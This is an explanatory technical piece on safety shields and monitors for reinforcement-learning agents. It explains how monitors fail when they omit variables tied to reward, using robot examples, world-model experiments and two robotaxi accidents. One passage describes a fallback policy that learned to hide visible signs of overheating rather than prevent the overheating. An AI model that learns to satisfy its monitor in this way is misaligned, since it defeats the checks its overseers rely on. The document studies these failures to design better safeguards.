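AlwaysSafe is an algorithm for an agent that must keep its expected cost below a limit while learning. The agent starts with a correct, cost-model-irrelevant abstract model, but does not know the rewards or the full transition probabilities. Simão and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small example in which a variable y affects only reward.

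The system first moves to a state with y = 0 with probability p, and otherwise to one with y = 1. The agent then chooses between actions a and b. Action a always has a cost of 1, and b always has a cost of 0. Action a earns a reward of 1 if y = 0, and b earns a reward of 1 if y = 1. In the experiments, p is 0.9 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1.

An agent that ignores y can choose a at most 10% of the time, so its expected reward is at most 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that reads y can choose b whenever y = 1, which incurs no cost, and choose a with probability 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11.1%, when y = 0. Its expected cost is still 0.1, but its expected reward is 0.2.

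This second policy is safe only if the agent knows p, which the abstract model doesn't contain. Suppose the agent's data are compatible with any p between 0.85 and 0.95, and the agent optimistically assumes 0.85. It then chooses a with probability 0.1 / 0.85, or about 11.8%, when y = 0. The true expected cost is about 0.106, which is over the limit. The agent breaks the constraint even though the abstraction is exact, because it reads a dropped variable without knowing how that variable behaves.

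AlwaysSafe therefore computes two policies before each episode. The abstract policy reads only the variables in the abstract model. The ground policy reads the full state. Simão and colleagues test three ways of choosing between them:

- The cautious version always uses the abstract policy.
- The testing version uses the ground policy if its expected cost stays within the limit in every full model compatible with the data, and otherwise uses the abstract policy.
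- The tightening version lowers the limit used for planning until the ground policy passes that test. If the lowered limit becomes impossible to meet, it uses the abstract policy.

Simão and colleagues prove that the abstract policy never exceeds the limit, no matter how little the agent knows about the full model. The versions that test and tighten stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true model lies outside the set compatible with the data. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed it.

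### What happened in the experiments

The original paper reports three experiments. Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds one with a taxi that must not run out of fuel and another with a longer chain of choices like those between a and b.

| Environment | What the abstract model drops | Limit on expected cost | Result for AlwaysSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
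| Loop of three states | the whole state | 3 | only the tightening version reached the best safe policy |
| Choice between a and b | y | 0.1 | only the tightening version reached the best safe policy |
| Walk beside a cliff | nothing | 2 | the cautious version lost less reward during training than the comparison algorithm |
| Taxi with fuel | the passenger's location and destination | 0 | the cautious version did not find the best policy |
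| Chain of 20 positions | y | 0.5 | the tightening version reached the best safe policy |

AlwaysSafe kept its expected cost within the limit in all five environments. The main comparison algorithm, an optimistic learner without the abstract model, exceeded the limit in all five, and in the cliff environment it did so for hundreds of episodes. These results are averages over 100 runs.

The taxi is the closest of these to the warehouse. Its abstraction is exact because the passenger has no effect on the fuel in the simulation. But a policy without information about the passenger can't determine where to drive, so the cautious version never learned to do the job well, although it never ran out of fuel. The tightening version couldn't help because the limit was already zero. A shield avoids the problem of missing information by dropping the variable only from its own model, so the agent can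 still read it.

In the cliff environment, the agent incurs costs for walking near the cliff, while a fall incurs no cost but reduces its reward by 100. The guarantee therefore limits how much the agent walks near the cliff on average, but does not directly limit falls.

In the experiments, the agent also used narrower margins of error than the proof requires when deciding which full models were compatible with the data, and these margins didn't depend on δ. The probability of 1 − δ therefore doesn't apply to the runs in which the agent tested or tightened its policy. The guarantee for the abstract policy doesn't use these margins, so it is unaffected.

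### Who checks the arrows?

All of these guarantees assume that someone has supplied a correct abstract model. Simão and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nobody should deploy a learning agent without thoroughly understanding what makes it safe. They built the environments for their experiments, so they knew every dependency. In a real warehouse, an engineer would have to decide which dependencies to include in the model.

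AlwaysSafe does not check those decisions separately. It calculates the expected cost of its abstract policy from the abstract model, which would not reveal a missing arrow. Simão and colleagues leave for future work how well the algorithm would work with an approximate abstract model.

Learning the graph from data is possible in principle. In another chapter of his thesis, Simão estimates the dependencies between variables from recorded data, given a maximum number of parents per variable. The method is meant to find a policy that earns at least as much reward as the one that produced the data, and its guarantee covers only reward, not hazards.

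## How can a reward variable change the hazard?

A designer can safely drop a reward variable if no chain of influence leads from it to the hazard. Such a chain is easy to miss because the variable may seem unrelated to danger in a description of the job. A parcel's weight can change how a robot brakes. The state of a task can change how people or other machines behave, or whether an emergency manoeuvre works. Work can also have lasting effects, such as heat in a motor, that make later actions more dangerous. Some variables affect only the agent's own choices, which matters for some monitors but not others.

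### Load and braking distance

The most direct influence is physical. If a robot of mass m travels at speed v and its brakes supply a constant force F, it stops after a distance of

d = m · v² / (2F)

A parcel that adds 30% to the mass therefore adds 30% to the stopping distance. Hunt and colleagues' rule for stopping before an obstacle uses a fixed braking rate, and this parcel would reduce the true rate to about 77% of that value.

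The formula applies only while the brakes are the limiting factor. If the wheels slip first, the braking force comes from friction with the floor, which grows in proportion to the mass. On a level floor the mass then cancels out, and a loaded robot stops in the same distance as an empty one. So to decide whether load belongs in the shield, the designer has to know what limits the braking as well as how much the parcels weigh.

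MiR's *Test braking distance*, an instruction page for installing warehouse robots, lists payload weight among the factors that lengthen braking, along with speed, slope and a slippery floor. The load's position also matters, because a robot takes longer to stop if the load's centre of gravity is behind the drive wheels. MiR tells installers to test the brakes with the lightest, heaviest and largest loads, and with any load that has unusual properties. A variable that records only "empty" or "loaded" may therefore be too coarse for a real robot, even though it is enough for the simple warehouse example.

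*AGV Having Dynamic Safety Zone* (2022), a patent published by the European Patent Office, describes a guided vehicle that detects when its payload differs significantly from a preset mass. The vehicle then either changes its speed or enlarges its safety zone.

A load also takes up space. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tests a filter that has to keep a carried object clear of battery terminals. When the filter's estimate of the object's size was off by 10 mm, the hazard rate rose to 12.0%. A 20 mm error in the terminal positions led to a rate of only 9.4%. Underestimating the object's size makes every gap look larger than it is, whereas position errors differ between terminals and can make a gap look smaller as easily as larger.

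*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu et al., 2026) simulates a drone flying between obstacles with an unknown payload while the wind repeatedly changes direction. The payload adds 30% to the drone's mass, so a command to swerve produces about 77% of the acceleration it would produce without the payload. A filter whose model left out the payload, the wind and air resistance avoided collisions in only 46% of 26 runs, while a filter given the true values avoided them in all 26. Because the first filter's model left out all three, the comparison doesn't show how many of the collisions were due to the payload.

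### The robot at the ledge

A shield that uses probabilities can misestimate an action's risk if it doesn't track the robot's load. In this example, the warehouse robot is two cells from the ledge, and its shield tracks only that distance. The shield allows any action with an estimated risk of at most 0.05.

When an empty robot drives on, it advances one cell and stops. A loaded robot slides over the ledge with probability 0.2, and otherwise it also stops after one cell. The designer estimates the risk of driving on from records of past trips, of which 10% were loaded:

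0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02

This is below the limit, so the shield allows every robot to drive on.

Now a learning agent takes over. It earns its reward by carrying parcels, so after training it always has one when it reaches this spot. Its risk on each trip is 0.2. If the trips are independent, the probability of at least one fall in ten trips is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The designer's estimate leads to a very different forecast:

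1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The pooled estimate of 0.02 is correct for the recorded trips, in which the robots were seldom loaded. The agent is always loaded, so its chance of falling is ten times that estimate and four times the limit. A shield that tracked load would stop a loaded robot and let an empty one drive on.

Collecting more data would correct the estimate, but slowly. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trips, 100 of them loaded, with 20 falls. The designer adds each of the agent's trips to the records and recalculates. After n loaded trips, the expected estimate is

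(20 + 0.2n) / (1000 + n)

This reaches 0.05 when n is 200. By then the agent has fallen about 40 times. With 10,000 trips in the original records, reaching 0.05 would take 2,000 more trips and about 400 falls, so a larger set of original records makes the shield slower to react.

### Averages that depend on the policy

The same thing can happen with any abstraction that merges states with different risks. An estimate for abstract state z and action a is an average over the states s in the fibre of z:

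estimated risk(z, a) = Σ w(s) · risk(s, a)

These are the weights in Simão and colleagues' abstract model. When a program learns such a model from data, w(s) is the fraction of recorded uses of action a in abstract state z that occurred in state s, so it depends on how often the policy visits s and how often it chooses a there.

Both parts can mislead the designer. Suppose the records come from experienced human drivers who can see the load and always brake two cells from the ledge when the robot is carrying something. Every recorded case of driving on then involves an empty robot, so the estimated risk is zero. These drivers are safer than the ones who produced the estimate of 0.02, but their data would make the shield underestimate even further the risk of driving on with a load.

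Starre and colleagues discuss when an agent can learn an accurate abstract model from its own experience. Two of the conditions they mention are a fixed policy, which keeps the weights from drifting, and an abstraction that is a bisimulation, for which the weights make no difference. The robot at the ledge meets neither condition, because its policy changes as it learns and its load affects whether it falls.

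An agent that explores at random picks up few parcels, so its early data come mostly from empty trips. As it learns what earns reward, more of its trips are loaded. In this warehouse, the early estimate therefore increasingly understates the hazard as the robot gets better at its task. If the robot were rewarded for something it does while empty, learning would make the same estimate overstate the hazard instead.

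None of this requires the agent to look for mistakes in its shield. It only has to learn that parcels are worth carrying.

Could a penalty for falling solve the problem? Jansen and colleagues' warehouse simulation gives 20 points for delivering a package and takes away 500 for a collision. If the same numbers applied to the ledge, a loaded robot that drove on would expect

0.8 · 20 − 0.2 · 500 = −84

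points, compared with zero if it braked and gave up on the delivery. An agent that can see its own load would eventually learn to brake. But it would learn this by falling, and the purpose of a shield is to prevent accidents during learning. The penalty also has to be large enough. At 20 points per delivery, driving on remains profitable with any penalty below 80.

### Pac-Man's power capsules

A reward variable can change the hazard even if it doesn't affect the agent's own movements, because others may react to it. A customer may walk towards a robot that is carrying their parcel and keep out of the way of an empty one. A shield that predicts where people will walk would then need to take the parcel into account, even if it weighed almost nothing.

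Pac-Man's ghosts behave similarly when the game has power capsules. Jansen and colleagues predicted the ghosts' moves without considering tokens, which was adequate because they modelled only dots. The capsule example below is invented for illustration and is not one of their experiments, but its rules come from the software behind their implementation, a teaching version of Pac-Man from the University of California, Berkeley.

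In DeNero and Klein's *pacman.py*, when Pac-Man eats a capsule, every ghost becomes scared for its next 40 moves. A scared ghost moves at half speed. If Pac-Man touches it, he gains 200 points and the ghost returns to its starting position. If he touches a ghost that isn't scared, he loses 500 points and the game. Eating the capsule earns no points, so its only value to the agent is its effect on the ghosts.

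The software includes two kinds of ghost. The default one chooses among its legal moves at random, whether or not it is scared. The other, in DeNero and Klein's *ghostAgents.py*, usually chases Pac-Man, or flees when scared. It splits a probability of 0.8 equally among the best moves for chasing or fleeing, and the other 0.2 equally among all its legal moves.

Suppose such a ghost reaches a crossroads with Pac-Man straight ahead. The rules don't let it turn back, so it can go forward, left or right. Going forward brings it closer, while either turn takes it further away. The probability that it goes forward is

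- 0.8 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.87 if it isn't scared;
- 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 if it is.

Positions don't show whether a ghost is scared or dangerous, so a shield that uses only positions has to apply a single probability of coming forward to both. If a quarter of the ghost moves in its data came from scared ghosts, that probability is 0.67, which understates how often a dangerous ghost comes forward. An agent that has learned to hunt for capsules will also produce more data about scared ghosts than a beginner does, so the estimate again depends on the policy.

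If all the data came from ghosts that weren't scared, the shield would be too cautious. It would treat every ghost as dangerous and would often stop Pac-Man from chasing the scared ones, which are worth 200 points.

Capsules also break the separation by changing what counts as a hazard. Touching a ghost is always a hazard in the version with only dots, but with capsules it's a hazard only if that ghost's timer has run out. The timer is therefore part of the hazard's definition as well as its dynamics. It is part of the definition even for the default ghosts, which choose their direction without regard to the timer.

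The shield needs a separate timer for each ghost, not a single "capsule active" variable. When Pac-Man eats a scared ghost, that ghost's timer drops to zero, and it comes back dangerous while the others are still scared. Each timer has 41 possible values, from 0 to 40, so four ghosts multiply the number of states by 41⁴, or about 2.8 million. If the shield looks only ten turns ahead, it can treat all timers above ten alike, because none of them will run out in that time. That leaves 12 values per ghost and a factor of about 21,000. The shield must also track any capsule that Pac-Man could reach within ten turns, because eating one restarts the timers.

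A designer can still leave the dots out of the model. Pac-Man eats both dots and capsules on the way to a higher score, and a designer who grouped them as "reward items" would have to treat them alike.

### When the backup no longer works

Many monitors allow a risky action because the system could still retreat afterwards. A variable that has no effect on the action itself can still make it unsafe by removing the option to retreat.

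A designer might classify battery charge as a reward variable because it determines how many deliveries a robot can make before recharging. Suppose the robot's route crosses a truck lane, and its backup policy is to reverse 30 metres into a safe bay. If reversing uses 1% of the battery every 10 metres, a robot with 80% charge can reach the bay, but a robot with 2% stops 10 metres short, possibly in the path of a truck. A filter that simulates the backup without tracking charge will approve the crossing for both robots.

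In Pranger and Könighofer's risk formula, both robots have the same probabilities for their next position when they drive into the lane. The robots differ in the lowest risk achievable from there, because no policy can get the one with 2% charge to the bay. If the designer tests only whether charge affects the next move forward, charge will look irrelevant. The test has to cover every action the backup might use, including ones the agent rarely takes.

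The load can also change what counts as a safe stop. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical robot that makes the same delivery twice, first with an empty container and then with one full of water, and each time a person steps into its path. An abrupt stop works with the empty container but throws water from the full one towards the person. A gentler stop could avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot starts braking earlier. The load therefore affects both when the monitor has to intervene and what it should do. Tsai and colleagues also cite a test in which a robot arm spilled water when it stopped in 0.73 seconds, but tilted the water much less when it took 0.87 seconds.

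Even cancelling the task may not be a safe fallback. A household robot that abandons a drink delivery is still holding the drink, and Tsai and colleagues argue that it should secure the load before starting anything else. A monitor that responds to danger by cancelling the current task therefore needs information about what the robot is carrying.

The backup in AL-Sunni and colleagues' drone simulation was especially weak. If the filter could not find a command that met all its safety conditions, it passed on the original command, which steered straight for the goal without regard to obstacles. Three filters in the comparison estimated the wind and payload together as an extra force, but did not estimate how the payload weakened the drone's response to commands. They avoided collisions in 62%, 69% and 88% of runs. Every collision came after the filter found no acceptable command near an obstacle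 and passed on the original one.

### Heat and other things that build up

Some hazards build up from actions that are harmless on their own. Simão and colleagues mention a robot arm that can overheat if it moves too often. They suggest the safety model could count how many times the motor ran in the last hour and limit consecutive movements. They leave the arm's target location out of the model, which is reasonable if every movement takes about the same effort.

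Suppose each lift heats the motor by 3 °C, the motor loses 1 °C a minute until it is back at room temperature, and it fails above 80 °C. If the motor starts at 20 °C, lifting once every three minutes keeps it near that temperature, while lifting every minute heats it by a net 2 °C a minute and brings it to the limit after half an hour. The danger comes from accumulated heat rather than any single lift, so a shield needs a record of past work to determine when to stop the arm. Reward changes the hazard by determining the pace of work, since an agent rewarded for each lift has an incentive to work as fast as it can.

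Counting lifts is simple, but the designer has to choose the limit carefully. With at most 20 lifts in any hour, the motor has time to lose all the heat it gains. A limit of 29 is too high, even though 29 lifts in 29 minutes take the motor only to 78 °C. After resting for the remainder of the hour, the motor is still at 47 °C, and if the arm then begins another burst, the motor overheats on the seventeenth lift. The count for the last hour doesn't include how hot the motor was when that hour began. A shield that tracked temperature would avoid this problem.

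Whether a shield can drop one variable also depends on which others it tracks. A shield that tracks the motor's temperature can ignore a score such as the number of parcels moved today. Without the temperature, the number of recent parcels helps to predict overheating, because the lifts that move parcels also heat the motor. A designer therefore can't label a variable "irrelevant to safety" once and reuse the label for every shield.

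The robot may not be able to easily measure what builds up. In another of Tsai and colleagues' scenarios, a robot is rinsing a dark cloth it used to wipe up paint when someone interrupts it. Later it is told to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint is left. A monitor that deleted its record of the first task when the second began would let the robot stain the chair. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction on using the cloth should remain until the robot has evidence that the cloth is clean, and that a "cleaned" entry in the task record isn't enough, because the robot may have started rinsing without finishing. Simulated training usually resets the world between episodes, which hides this kind of problem.

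### When only the agent's choices depend on the variable

In the simplest warehouse, the delivery target affects only where the robot decides to go. Whether a monitor needs the target depends on its assumptions about the robot's later actions.

Suppose a robot is about to enter an aisle that leads to two doors. The route to the near door stays well inside the platform and carries no risk. The route to the far door runs along the ledge, with a 10% chance of a fall. The agent always takes the route to its target. Three monitors would assess the risk of entering the aisle differently:

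| Assumption about later actions | Risk for a robot going to the near door | Risk for a robot going to the far door |
|---|---|---|
| The safest available | 0% | 0% |
| The most dangerous available | 10% | 10% |
| Those of the agent's current policy | 0% | 10% |

The monitors in the top two rows give the same answer for both robots, so they can drop the target. Each checks every route a robot could take from the aisle, and the target doesn't change which routes exist.

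Jansen and colleagues' shield is based on the optimistic assumption. It lets both robots enter the aisle and relies on a later check to block the route along the ledge if the risk there is too high. They also describe a more conservative shield based on the pessimistic assumption. Its estimate covers whatever the agent does later, including any choice based on a variable that the shield doesn't track. But such a shield may forbid too much, and in some states may leave the agent with no permitted action.

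A monitor that forecasts the current policy can be more precise. It can let the robot with the near target through and stop the one that would walk along the ledge, but only if it knows each robot's target. If it doesn't, and 40% of parcels go to the far door, it forecasts an average risk of 4% for every robot. That is below a 5% limit, so every robot is let through, although the true risk for a robot going to the far door is 10%. The average again depends on the mix, and here a change in customers' orders could shift it without any change in the agent's policy.

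Gatekeeper, the filter that simulates the agent until its backup has to take over, belongs to this group. So does approximate model-based shielding, which simulates the agent's policy in a learned model of the environment. These methods need every variable the policy uses, because they have to give it realistic inputs at each simulated step. For a simple policy, that may mean adding only the target. But many agents choose their actions with a neural network that takes a whole camera image as input and can respond to anything in view, including objects with no physical connection to the hazard. A designer can't forecast such an agent's behaviour from a list of safety-relevant variables, because the colour of a parcel label could send the robot down a different aisle.

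## What happens when a real machine's monitor lacks the variable?

In the examples so far, a designer chose the monitor's variables and could have chosen others. A monitor that learns from camera images has no list of chosen variables. It can lack a variable because the camera doesn't capture it, and the designer may not notice. Experiments with a robot arm show how such a monitor fails and the drawbacks of making it safer. Two road accidents involved related failures, although no designer in either case had dropped a variable because it seemed to affect only reward.

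### Safety filters that read images

Equations for sweets spilling out of an open bag are hard to write, but a spill is easy to recognise in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a safety filter on a world model. This learned model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes with each action.

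A classifier ℓ gives a latent z a negative score if it shows a hazard and a positive score otherwise. A learning algorithm then estimates a value for each latent:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent, and the maximum runs over all actions. The value is negative if the latent already shows a hazard, or if every available action eventually leads to one. When the value gets too low, the filter replaces the agent's action with the highest-value action.

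Shields computed as games use the same backward reasoning, but here both the states and the transitions come from the learned model. Nakamura and colleagues therefore claim only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". If the latent contains nothing about temperature, the filter can't tell a warm pan from a dangerously hot one.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such cases on a real robot arm. They distinguish two kinds of failure:

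- In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is violating the safety requirement now.
- In a prediction gap, a violation is visible once it happens, but the observations aren't enough to predict it reliably.

In the experiments, the estimation gap concerns a variable that is part of the hazard's definition, while the prediction gap concerns one that affects only the hazard's dynamics.

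### Wax on a hotplate

In the first experiment, the robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must heat the wax without ever letting it exceed 72 °C. Temperature measures both progress and danger, so a designer can't treat it as only a task variable and leave it out of the monitor. An ordinary camera sometimes shows that part of the wax has melted, but only an infrared camera shows the temperature directly.

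Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down by remote control. They trained one world model on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. The safety labels for both came from the infrared camera, so even the model trained only on ordinary images learned from correct labels.

The researchers then built a filter on each model and tested it on a policy that kept the pan on the hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter with infrared succeeded in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed in 17 of 20.

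On average, the camera-only filter took over before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was, so a late alarm doesn't explain most of these failures. A filter can learn that it should intervene without learning what to do next. An engineer who checked only the timing of its interventions could easily miss this problem.

The world model's forecasts suggest why the fallback failed. Kim and colleagues gave each model three time steps from a recording held out from training, and had it predict the next 16 from the robot's actions alone. The camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. Both missed real overheating in roughly 2% of cases. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan safely, but the camera-only model predicted that this would make the wax overheat. A fallback policy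 trained on such forecasts is unlikely to learn to lift the pan.

A simulation in the same paper isolates the problem with a vehicle that heats up inside a hot region and cools down outside it. The safety requirement limits the vehicle's heat, but the ordinary image doesn't show that the vehicle has overheated until the vehicle leaves the region. With infrared, the fallback policy drives out before the vehicle gets too hot. Without infrared, the policy learns to prevent visible evidence of overheating instead of overheating itself, so it stops the vehicle inside the region, where the vehicle overheats but the image never shows any damage.

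### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or filled with rice, and the hazard is spilling more than five grains. The camera shows any rice on the plate but not the bottle's contents. A touch sensor on one of the robot's fingers gives some information about them, presumably because a full bottle presses on it differently.

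Kim and colleagues trained a camera-only model and a model with touch on 650 tilting and pouring motions, half of them with an empty bottle. They then ran a policy trained to pour in 50 trials with a full bottle. At each decision, the world model simulated the next 16 steps, and they recorded the highest predicted probability of a spill. They didn't let the shield intervene, so they could compare these predictions with real spills.

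The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch did so for only one sequence.

A full and an empty bottle belong to the same fibre because they look identical to the camera until rice comes out, even though the same tilt is hazardous only for the full one. But the missing information may not explain the whole error. Suppose half the bottles are full, and a tilt always spills rice from a full bottle and never from an empty one. A forecaster who can't see inside should then predict a 50% chance of a spill, rather than a chance below 20%. Kim and colleagues describe the camera-only forecasts as miscalibrated, meaning the predicted probabilities don't match how often spills happen.

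Even a forecast of 50% would have misled in these trials, since every bottle was full. The robot at the ledge had the same problem because its shield averaged over loaded and empty trips, but the agent always carried a parcel.

The gap barely shows in overall accuracy. In a separate test on recordings that included both full and empty bottles, the camera-only model predicted the outcome correctly in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. The two models made the same prediction in most cases, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was correct about three times as often as the camera-only model.

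### How much does an image reveal?

A designer would like to find an estimation gap before the robot burns anything. Kim and colleagues propose a test based on mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something else. Let X be the observation and Y the safety label, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Their mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

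H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 if it reveals nothing about the label to 1 if it fully determines the label.

The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate exactly. Kim and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier on the world model's encoding of the observation. The classifier outputs a probability Q(Y | X) for each label, and they use its average error in place of H(Y | X):

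I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log Q(Y | X)]

An imperfect classifier's average error can be larger than the true remaining uncertainty but not smaller, so the result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

| Observation | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: classifier accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed | Rice: classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
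| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

For the wax, 0.221 against 0.801 is a much clearer warning than 87.0% against 96.9%, because accuracy can look high when most cases are safe. Only about 10% of cases in the wax forecasts were unsafe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time.

The camera's score of 0.962 for the rice is excellent, but the camera-only model still made dangerous forecasts. The score measures only whether a spill is visible now, so it can't reveal a prediction gap. To find one, the designer has to compare forecasts with what later happens, especially when an extra sensor changes the forecast.

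A low score is also ambiguous, because the image may contain information that the encoder loses or that a simple classifier can't extract. And the test requires correct safety labels. The wax labels came from the infrared camera, so a designer with only the ordinary camera could not have calculated the 0.221. In general, a monitor can't detect from its inputs alone that a variable is missing from them.

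### Safer robots that do less

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also looked for ways to make the camera-only robots safer without one.

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only ordinary images but has to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images, so the robot needs the infrared camera only during training. The temperatures in the table are converted from the image brightness they report, assuming that brightness rises evenly with temperature across the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77 °C. The figure after ± is the spread between trials.

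| World model | Pan lifted in 20 trials | Temperature when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 3 | 69 ± 6 °C |
| Ordinary camera, with infrared in training | 20 | 67 ± 4 °C |
| Ordinary camera and infrared | 20 | 71 ± 1.5 °C |

Infrared training taught the model what to do but not when to do it. The new model's images removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty about safety, no more than before, because training can't add information to a picture. A separate encoder for the safety filter would face the same limit. But the model's forecasts improved, and its fallback policy learned to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether the improvement came from better latents or from better predictions of how the latents change.

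The drawback is that the robot stops heating earlier and less predictably. If a recipe required 70 °C, this filter would often make the robot lift the pan too soon, while the filter with infrared would usually let the pan get hot enough.

For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and adjusted the shield's threshold. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they noted the highest probability the model had predicted beforehand. They wanted the shield to let through at most about 12% of the action sequences that cause spills. With 50 recordings, conformal prediction sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these probabilities, so the shield would have missed five of the recorded spills. The threshold was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

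Kim and colleagues then ran each shield 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. With a full bottle, both shields let the robot spill rice in 14% of trials, close to the target. The camera-only shield achieved this by also blocking most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, it allowed just 18% of them, while the shield with touch allowed 60%.

The 12% limit applies only if future spills resemble the recorded ones statistically, so a new pouring policy could invalidate it. The method also needs examples of the hazard to calibrate the shield. A team can easily spill rice 50 times, but pushing 50 loaded robots off a ledge would be impractical.

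Adding one sensor improved the result in both tasks, which is strong evidence that a missing variable can defeat a monitor. The experiments provide less evidence about how often this happens elsewhere, because Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which they knew what was missing. They acknowledge that such gaps are harder to find in more complex environments.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a software design that repeatedly discarded information about where she had been.

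The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of an object in that class and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). If the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary.

The vehicle's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

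| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
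| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

A single position doesn't show which way something is moving. Each time the classification changed, the software lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was already in the car's path.

This resembles a dropped variable because her movement affected the hazard but was missing from the prediction. Just after a change of classification, the software could not distinguish an object standing in the next lane from a person walking out of it, although driving on is safe only in the first case. It also resembles the household robot that loses its record of paint on a cloth when a new task begins, since both systems discard safety-relevant history because something else has changed.

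But Uber's software used movement whenever the classification stayed the same, so its engineers hadn't decided that movement was irrelevant to safety. Classification also isn't a reward variable, and the flaw was in the driving software's own predictions, not in a separate monitor with a smaller model of the world.

The crash had other causes besides the lost history. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay designed to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. It then planned only to slow down gradually, because the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also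 disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. However, this version also classified the woman correctly and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough by itself to avoid the collision.

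### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then almost immediately started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

In a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering consultancy Exponent explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit and how severe the collision was, and used both estimates to choose a response. To locate the impact, it used the tracked position of the object just before contact. But the car blocked most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. The sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane,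 so the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

For a frontal collision of this kind, the software would have made an emergency stop. For the supposed side collision, it selected a pull-over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its map, so the car began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath.

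Pulling over is meant to reduce risk by getting a stopped car out of traffic, but in this case it became the hazard. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, such a condition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

The car stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body interfered with its wheels. The software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others, but not that someone was trapped. According to Koopman, the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

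The software chose its response as if a variable had been dropped. It classified the event as a "side collision", just as it would have if she had been lying beside the car. Pulling over might be reasonable in that situation, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. As with the robot that reverses out of a truck lane on a nearly empty battery, the safety of the fallback depended on something the decision didn't take into account correctly.

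The important difference is that Cruise's software did include the pedestrian's position, but the value was wrong. No designer would have mistaken that position for a task variable. The error was partly an estimation problem like the one with the wax, because the sensors used to locate the collision couldn't detect most of her body. The ordinary camera in the wax experiment couldn't show what was needed, but the car's side camera did, because her feet and lower legs were visible in it throughout the manoeuvre.

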